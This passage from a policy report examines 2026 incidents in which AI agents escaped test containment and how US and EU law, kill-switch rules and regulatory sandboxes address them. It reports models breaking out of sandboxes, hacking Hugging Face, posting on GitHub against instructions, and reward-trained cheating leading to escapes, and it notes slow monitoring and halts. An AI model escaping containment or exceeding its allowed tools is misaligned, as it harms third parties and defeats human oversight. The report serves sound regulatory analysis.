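These measures didn't prevent another escape. On September 20, a research model in training got limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. That was five times the limit OpenAI had set in August for ruling out a false alarm.

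OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets out the rules it now follows:

- **No live internet in frontier training.** Models practise on a stored collection of web pages, so they can learn to browse without touching real sites.
- **A faster halt.** A central system called Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Every job needs the system's permission to continue, so stopping it does not depend on the job's own software.
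- **Safety cases and reviews.** A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release to the public.

The 35 seconds start when staff give the order to stop. In June, staff never gave that order, and in September they took more than two hours to act. A faster switch would have saved little time in either case. The 30-minute rule addresses the longer delay before the order, but it works only if people follow it.

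The commitment to train offline is also provisional. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like. OpenAI's safety cases are at an early stage. In September, the company called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

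OpenAI still allows internal deployment, which a strict development tier would forbid. On July 20, the company disclosed that an internally deployed model had posted on public pages of GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite an instruction to work only through the messaging service Slack. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused the deployment and later resumed it on a limited scale. Banning internal deployment would remove this risk, but the company would lose a way to learn how a model behaves in ordinary work before customers get it.

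### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the US government a say in when a model is shut down. Lieu argues that the government lacks suitable tools. On June 12, the government used an export-control order to get Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline because it considered their safeguards inadequate. Officials had no option between doing nothing and shutting the models down worldwide.

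The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that sell access to a model and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the model's training computation would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop the model from producing output, or shut it down entirely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

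The graduated powers are meant to match the response to the danger. When there is a credible risk of a serious incident, a company might slow the model down, limit who can use it, disable one of its capabilities, or suspend or shut down the whole model. It might also move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. For example, a hospital whose scheduling software relied on a suspended model could keep booking patients with last year's version. The bill directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring these powers, but does not impose them itself. The Secretary must also weigh the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

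Emergency orders have a higher threshold. The Secretary could issue one only after determining that a serious incident had already occurred, and the action ordered would have to be proportionate. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill is a poor fit for the incidents of 2026. It defines a serious incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so the definition may not cover it, even though *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, cites the breach as a reason for the bill. The government could argue that an attack on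 a real company is no longer part of a test, since the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exemption to conduct that stays inside that environment. The bill would also miss a company that built frontier models but sold none of them, which is the kind of company a development tier would allow.

Even if those gaps were closed, the power to halt a model would help only if someone knew the model had escaped. Nobody looked at Claude's April runs until months after they had finished.

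### Failing containment or poor management?

One explanation for these incidents is that models are becoming too capable to contain. OpenAI said its earlier models stopped when they hit a barrier, while the one that posted on GitHub often kept trying. In the Hugging Face case, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, which an inspector checking for known flaws would not have found. OpenAI has since used AI agents to attack its own defences. They found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

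The other explanation is that companies managed containment badly, under rules that no regulator enforced. Nobody had closed the connections at Irregular. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, and in September it missed its own deadline. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers also blame human error for the Hugging Face breach. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says that describing a model as "going rogue" shifts the blame away from the people who ran the experiment.

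Outside enforcement was weak. In July, Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI (Roll Call, 2026), so only state laws and general statutes applied. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during development for its most dangerous category of models, but the company's own leaders and board committee decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

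Poor management explains more of what went wrong in 2026 than model capability does. Even at Hugging Face, where the models found a new flaw, people had weeks to stop them. But an open connection does little damage when a model is too weak to exploit what it finds on the other side, so companies may have made the same mistakes for years without consequences. As models improve, developers have to get routine precautions right almost every time. After July, OpenAI had more reason than anyone to be careful, yet it lost control of another model about ten weeks later.

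A model's inclination to attack its surroundings also matters, and it doesn't simply rise with capability. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Anthropic tested the effect by training a model in 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, but it had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. In Anthropic's real incidents, an older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest one stopped. The company cautions that three cases are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic later reported that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

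The number of failures doesn't settle the question either. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, a company that carried out a million runs would expect about 43 intrusions. But the rate may not apply elsewhere, because all six runs involved a single vendor. It is better evidence about Irregular's setup than about how often Claude would get out of a properly sealed environment.

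In a better test, independent inspectors would first confirm that the environment was set up correctly. They would then give successive models the same time and computing power to escape, fixing each flaw a model found before trying again. If every new generation escaped from an environment that had held its predecessor, models' ability to escape would be improving faster than containment. The failures of 2026 would look correctable if stronger models eventually found no new flaws and stayed inside. OpenAI already runs attacks of this kind continually, so it may have much of the evidence, but a regulator would need the results from each round, including the failed attempts.

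The regulator would also need every developer and vendor to report all escapes and near misses, along with the number of runs. It should compare how long each company takes to stop an escaped model with how long the model needs to do damage. At Hugging Face, the agents did much of the damage within 13 hours, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that they were responsible. If companies that faced inspections and penalties still couldn't stop their models in time, it would be much harder to blame poor management.

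## What does existing law require before a model is released?

The containment failures of 2026 happened during testing, and some of the models involved were not yet on sale. Product law usually applies once a company offers something to customers, so regulators first had to establish whether they had authority over a test. The EU AI Act goes furthest in regulating development, but it exempts much research. In the United States, state laws mostly require frontier developers to disclose what they do, while the federal government has relied on export controls and voluntary commitments.

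### The EU's exemptions for research

Two exemptions in Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act matter most for frontier development. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

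The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on what a model is for, and it can last as long as the model does. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, which Google DeepMind helped build for research on animal behaviour. The exemption in Article 2(8) also covers commercial products, but only until they come into use, so a company would rely on it while training its next chatbot.

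Under Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, all other AI systems remain subject to the law even when researchers use them. For example, the law still covers an ordinary coding assistant when a physics department uses it.

The Act's requirements before release depend largely on two legal phrases. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, including the company's own use. The Act applies the second phrase to AI systems but not to general-purpose models. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the software and permissions that let the network act.

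### Whether internal deployment counts

Developers often use a model themselves well before they sell it. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo, writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act usually covers it anyway:

1. A frontier model does little useful work alone. Staff use it through a system that connects it to files, code and other tools.
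2. A company that makes such a system available for its own use in the EU puts it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even if nobody outside the company has access.

The argument depends on a link to the EU. An engineer in Paris using an internal coding agent would be one. If the agent ran in California and a colleague in Paris only received its results, that might also be enough, because the Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

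The opposing reading, that the Act does not cover models before release, is closer to the text of the articles. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, and its definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* likewise describes research and development before release as outside the Act's scope.

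Apollo's argument is weakest where it relies on Recital 97. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override one. Pistillo relies on this principle to reject a reading of another recital that would have widened the exemption for science. A developer could use the same principle against Apollo, arguing that Recital 97 stretches "placing on the market" to cover something that never reaches a market. Pistillo also accepts that reading the phrase very broadly would leave little difference between it and "putting into service".

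The Commission has nevertheless moved some way towards Apollo's position. Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a service for others. An unreleased model that runs a company's customer support would probably count as placed on the market.

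Apollo's reading also avoids an odd result. If the Act covered internal systems but not those built on general-purpose models, a company would have duties for a small program that ranks job applicants but none for a frontier model used across its whole business. For ordinary internal work, Apollo probably has the better argument. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind companies.

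Even if Apollo is right, a developer could claim the exemption for science. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, so that it would cover a deliberately flawed model built to study deception but not a model that helps design the company's next product. The two kinds of work are hard to separate in practice, because a discovery about how networks work may be used to train next year's model.

### When a test model gets out

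Even if the Act covers internal deployment, it would not cover every containment failure. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts testing before any deployment, internal or external. The Act would therefore cover the OpenAI model that posted on GitHub while working for staff, if its use had a link to the EU, but not a model that OpenAI had only tested, even if that model did far more damage.

The rule on real-world testing may not close this gap, because it seems to cover only planned trials. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. An accident in which a model attacks a company that its developer never meant to involve does not seem to fit that definition, though a regulator could argue that the model was operating in real-world conditions whatever the developer intended.

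Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts only work done before a model reaches the market, so a developer can't use it to exempt later tests of a model already on sale in Europe. Whether a research version is exempt may therefore depend on whether it counts as a new model or as a variant of one already on sale.

In September 2026, the legal news service MLex (2026) asked lawmakers and lawyers about the incidents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wanted the Commission to explain the exemption as soon as possible, and said the Act would need updating if it didn't cover a model that broke out of a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should read the law as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission answered that internal use, including the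 tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this answer didn't provide enough legal certainty.

By October, a Commission official was giving a different explanation. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts generally thought the Act did not apply to these incidents.

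The difference between the Commission's two explanations matters because it determines when a developer's duties begin. If internal testing can itself place a model on the market, the duties begin before anything goes wrong, and a regulator can ask whether the developer took precautions. If the Act applies only after an escape, they begin when containment has already failed. The October explanation is also hard to reconcile with the Act's text, because "placing on the market" requires a company to supply a model commercially, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by losing control of an agent.

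Third, the Commission could treat the escapes as evidence that the companies assessed risk badly. People familiar with its plans described the incidents to Bloomberg as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be the Commission's strongest case, since the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks from development as well as use. The Commission would still have to show that the duty covered the model in the test, or that the failure also affected a model the company was already selling.

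### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. On July 31, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not pass the information on.

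In late August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data, although their number and their timing, soon after the break-ins, made them look like a broad safety inquiry. A separate set, sent to developers the Commission did not name, covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

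The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October. It wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law. A formal case could produce the ruling Lagodinsky wanted, but probably only after a long dispute, since the companies could challenge a fine in court.

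### What the EU requires of the largest models

A model first has to count as general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is whether it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Narrow models don't qualify however large they are, so a model that only plays chess would fall outside the category even if it took 10^24 operations to train.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. This duty can arise during training, long before release. The developer may try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those models. A model like o1-mini, which was stronger than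 its training compute suggested, could therefore come under the rules.

The developer then has four main duties:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- **Risk management:** assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from development.
- **Incident reporting:** keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
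- **Security:** protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse.

A voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds detail to the Act. Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. The second promise is similar to a rule in a development tier, except that the company makes the judgement. Neither the Act nor the code requires an inspector to check a contained environment before a test begins.

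The duties can also fail to cover people who change a model after its release. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The researchers who cheaply removed Llama 2's safety training used far less than a third of its training compute.

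The European Commission can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, who told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models in the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. Scannell is right, however, that a withdrawal may achieve little if copies remain available online.

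All of these powers concern a model's place on the market. An order to withdraw a product does not obviously allow an official to stop a test of a model that isn't yet a product. The AI Office may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

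### Which incidents count as serious

The duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out in its guide to the Act. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
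- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit any category on this list. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure failed. The agents copied private code, but the owner kept its copy, so it is unclear whether this was serious harm to property. Theft of personal data might have involved fundamental rights, but a breach of code repositories doesn't necessarily expose personal data. The definition also refers to an AI system, while the reporting duty for frontier developers concerns models. A company could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't help much because, according to the law firm Freshfields, it covers only incidents with high-risk systems.

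The code of practice partly makes up for this. Its reporting commitment applies throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Companies have also reported more than a narrow reading of the Act would require. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had a report from OpenAI about agents that hijacked a German website in the spring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

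Near misses are a bigger problem. If OpenAI's agents had done no harm when staff first saw them online in May, none of the four outcomes had occurred, so the Act gave the company no clear duty to report the incident. But a report would have been most useful to a regulator then. For the same reason, aviation authorities collect reports of planes that nearly collide.

### State laws in the United States

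California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) expressly requires large frontier developers to address the risks of using their own models internally. The EU left open whether developers must do this. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's, after amendments that brought the two laws closer together.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue |
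| **Unreleased models** | A developer's safety framework must cover internal use | Similar to California |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents |
| **Time to report** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
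| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Both laws leave developers to choose their own precautions. In California, a company can face a penalty for breaking its published framework. An open connection might violate a framework that promises to keep tests off the internet, but the state has much less to enforce if the framework promises only "appropriate measures". A careful company that makes specific promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises.

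California's definition of a critical safety incident has gaps like those in Europe. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face breach caused neither. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. Even then, the state would have to show that the agents had deceived the company rather than just broken through its defences.

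An Illinois law on audits addresses a different part of the problem. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its framework, which the public can't tell from reading it. The value of these checks depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor would probably have found the open connection at Irregular by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment, but not by reading written policies alone.

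None of these state laws requires a licence to train a frontier model. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule. The state penalties are also small compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a company just above the American revenue threshold could face a fine many times larger in the EU than for a single violation in California.

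### Federal control over release

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to take Anthropic's Fable off the market, although no law had been written for that purpose. It later lifted the restriction, and Anthropic then released newer versions.

The government showed it could act quickly, but export law is a poor substitute for a rule on release. It is meant to control what foreign countries and people can obtain. It gives developers no safety standard to test a model against before release, and it is poorly suited to supervising a model that stays inside an American laboratory. Fable was also already available to customers, so the order worked as a recall, which can't undo what users have already done with a model.

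Some proposals in Washington would have the government evaluate frontier models without being able to block their release. A developer that ignored a finding that its model could hack into hospitals would still have trouble justifying that decision to customers, insurers and courts. But a company that feared losing its lead might accept that risk, and the government would have only the emergency powers it already has. In August, Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models, and a call by Google DeepMind's chief executive for a body to oversee frontier AI.

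The commitments the White House has obtained so far are voluntary. Under an accord signed on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. On December 3, the White House set a deadline of December 31 for both, and of January 31, 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. The companies are due to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. That may be harmless if the auditors spend the first weeks learning how each company works, but a company could choose an auditor that suits its existing controls and then press for standards that match them.

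### The missing parts of a development tier

Existing law provides more of the paperwork a development tier would need than of the physical controls. European regulators can learn that a developer is training a very large model, demand an account of the model's risks and have it withdrawn after release. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework. But no law described here requires dangerous tests to take place in a contained environment, requires an inspector to verify that environment, or clearly authorises an official to stop a test before release. The duties also fall mainly on developers, not on testing vendors like Irregular.

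The most important rule missing from EU law is a requirement to contain models during testing, and the EU could add it without abandoning its exemption for research. European chemicals law already treats small-scale scientific research more lightly than product development, but only if scientists work "under controlled conditions", which Pistillo explains means having procedures to limit people's exposure to the substance. The AI Act exempts testing before release with no such condition. If Article 2(8) exempted only tests in an independently checked, contained environment, developers could continue their research, but a company that left an outside connection open would lose the exemption even if no model had used it.

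## Do regulatory sandboxes already do this job?

The AI Act already provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which officials supervise tests of AI before release. These exist to help companies get products to market, although they look like the beginnings of a development tier. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has proposed a sandbox that would suspend federal rules for companies that test or sell AI.

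### How an EU sandbox works

Joining a sandbox is voluntary. Suppose a start-up has written a program that recommends whether a benefits office should accept a claim, and isn't sure how to meet the Act's requirements. Under Articles 57 and 58, it would go through four steps:

1. The start-up applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. It has to show that its program is not yet on the market, or has changed substantially since, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the EU's detailed rules. Small firms take part free of charge.
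2. The start-up and the authority agree a written plan for the tests.
3. The start-up tests the program while officials advise it on the law and look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If they find a significant risk that nobody can effectively mitigate, they can suspend the test or end it, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains.
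4. The authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, the results and the lessons. The start-up can use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the aim as faster access to the market, especially for small firms.

Under *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as published by ai-act-law.eu, authorities also cannot fine the start-up for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. It remains liable for damage to third parties, so if the program wrongly stopped somebody's housing benefit, the start-up might escape a fine but still have to pay compensation.

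A sandbox may include tests on real people, with safeguards that the authority and the company agree beforehand. Article 60 also allows companies to test many high-risk systems in the real world without joining a sandbox. High-risk systems, which companies may sell only if they meet set requirements, include programs that score borrowers or assess benefit claims. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces this chapter of the Act. The main conditions are:

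- The authority approves a testing plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with a possible extension of six more.
- Participants give informed consent under Article 61 and may withdraw at any time. There is a limited exception for law enforcement.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

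These conditions are easier to meet in a benefits office than on a power grid. A claimant can agree to take part, and an official can overturn a wrong refusal and pay the money owed. But nobody can get the consent of a whole town before testing grid software, or undo the harm after a blackout shuts down a hospital's ventilators.

Article 59 comes closer to a use tier. It lets sandbox participants reuse personal data to develop AI for certain public interests, including health care and the safety of critical infrastructure. They must keep the data in an isolated environment, and their work may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data they use. For example, a hospital could use last year's patient records to check whether a triage program would have chosen correctly, without using the program to make decisions about any patient.

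The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. An amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It also allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

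The delay may help, because sandboxes need skilled staff. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the World Bank has warned that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three problems for member states: building capacity, coordinating with each other, and attracting companies.

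### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

An EU sandbox mainly helps a company comply with the law. Senator Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would instead let a company stop complying with parts of the law for a time. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the program. Any company under federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a business in the United States or planned to set one up soon. Applicants would list the rules they wanted waived or modified and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks.

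The bill covers most federal agency rules, as well as guidance and published answers to frequently asked questions. It does not cover statutes or state laws. A lender could ask for relief from an agency's detailed rules on explaining loan refusals, but any duty in the statute itself would remain.

OSTP would send each application to the agencies whose rules it concerned. The agencies would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension, and OSTP would presume that an agency that missed the deadline had no objection. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule the agency. The director could also propose waivers for companies to use and overrule an agency that refused one, in effect deciding an appeal on OSTP's own proposal.

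A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times for two years each, so a company could be exempt from a rule for a decade. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach. Agencies could not punish the company for breaking a waived rule, but consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages. The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

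The bill's definition of risk leaves out much of what can go wrong in essential services. Agencies would consider danger to health, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and "economic damage", which the bill defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A fire started by a faulty smart thermostat would count, but a wrongly refused mortgage probably wouldn't unless the refusal was an unfair or deceptive practice.

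Cruz introduced the bill on September 10, 2025. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, so a new version would need their support.

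A sandbox for financial firms got further, as part of the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), 78 organisations objected that the sandbox would let firms deploy AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". The Senate failed to advance the bill in a procedural vote on September 15, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026).

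### Is it a route to general deregulation?

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls Cruz's bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's text largely supports this. It defines an AI product as anything that uses or contains AI, even in part, and the programme also covers production methods that use AI. A chemical plant that used AI to schedule maintenance could at least apply for relief from a safety rule.

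Each year, OSTP's director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress could consider under a fast-track procedure. The list is supposed to draw on companies' experience of operating safely without certain rules. But it would also include any covered rule that the director thought Congress should repeal "for any reason", so the director could apparently add rules that no company had tested operating without.

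The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports a federal sandbox. It argues that regulation has held back AI in health care, transport and finance, though not significantly in consumer products. A sandbox would let companies try products in these sectors and show regulators which rules are out of date. Cato's examples include an Arizona sandbox in which a start-up used AI to judge borrowers by their cash flow instead of their credit scores, a method that might help people with short credit histories. Cato also credits a California testing programme with helping to make driverless cars possible.

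Cato also cites a World Bank survey in which 88% of regulators reported that sandboxes had attracted new innovators, and half of the agencies that ran sandboxes had used the evidence to revise rules. The 88% figure is weak support because regulators were judging their own kind of programme. The revised rules are better evidence that regulators can learn from sandboxes, though a revision isn't necessarily an improvement.

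But Cato concedes several serious risks. A president could give favoured firms ten years of special treatment, or use waivers to get around Congress. The bill provides no money for the work it would create. Waivers might also become so valuable that companies would have little choice but to join, making the programme voluntary in name only. Cato wants Congress to consider limits on the scope and length of waivers, and a way to veto decisions to grant or refuse them.

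These concessions support much of the Center's objection. A sandbox could keep most of the benefits that Cato describes if it waived a named rule for a single trial, with a fixed end and a funded supervisor. Cruz's bill as written is closer to what the Center fears. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complains that the bill "treats Americans as test subjects". The bill would require companies to publish a warning about the risks, but it has no general requirement that people consent to a test. The EU's rules are stricter on this point.

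### Evidence from financial technology

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox for financial technology, and more than fifty countries have since introduced their own. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) measured how the UK sandbox affected firms. Because firms entered at different times, they could compare those already in the sandbox with those that had not yet joined. This is fairer than comparing participants with all other start-ups, since the regulator may have picked the better firms.

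After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any at all. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. Some of the increase in capital might have happened without the sandbox, if firms tended to apply when they were about to seek investment anyway.

For AI, the result suggests that a small company with an unfamiliar product may find investors more easily once a regulator has agreed to supervise it. It doesn't show that the product is safe, because the reported results cover funding, survival and patents, and a lender can do well on all three while wrongly refusing many applicants.

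The study is even less useful for predicting what would happen in frontier development. A company that can pay for a frontier training run doesn't need a regulator's help to find investors. Financial start-ups have another reason to join a sandbox, which is that they often need permission to serve customers. But a frontier developer needs no licence to train a model, and the AI Act already exempts much of its testing before release, so it has little reason to volunteer for supervision.

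### What a development tier could reuse

The main difference is that a sandbox may allow contact with the public during a test, while a development tier would not. For example, a sandbox may let a lender's program deal with real borrowers under supervision, because the goal is to put the program on the market.

| | EU sandbox | SANDBOX Act | Development tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Companies that apply | Companies that apply | Every frontier developer |
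| **What the company gains** | Advice and protection from fines | Relief from federal rules | Permission to continue development |
| **Contact with the public** | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with public warnings | None before release |
| **If a test becomes dangerous** | Officials can suspend it if nobody can mitigate the risk | OSTP can revoke the waiver if the company breaks its agreement and doesn't correct this within 30 days | Staff or inspectors stop it immediately |
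| **At the end** | An exit report that helps the product reach the market | Compliance with the rule, unless Congress has changed it | A decision on whether the model may leave containment |

Some of the procedures would still be useful, and the agreed plan is probably the easiest to adapt. For a contained test, it would list every network connection, the people who could stop the run, and the events that would require them to stop it. If the developer, the testing vendor and the regulator all had to sign the plan, they might discover a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular before the test began.

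Supervisors could also be on site. Article 60 already lets authorities inspect real-world tests unannounced, and a development tier could extend this power to contained tests. In an EU sandbox, officials suspend a test only if no effective mitigation is possible. In a development tier, they should stop the test as soon as a model may have escaped, and look for a remedy afterwards.

Supervisors would also need a different mission. Under Article 57, authorities must use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". An official who has spent months helping a company towards the market may hesitate to halt its most important test. A development tier should therefore give the power to stop a run to somebody whose job doesn't depend on the product's success.

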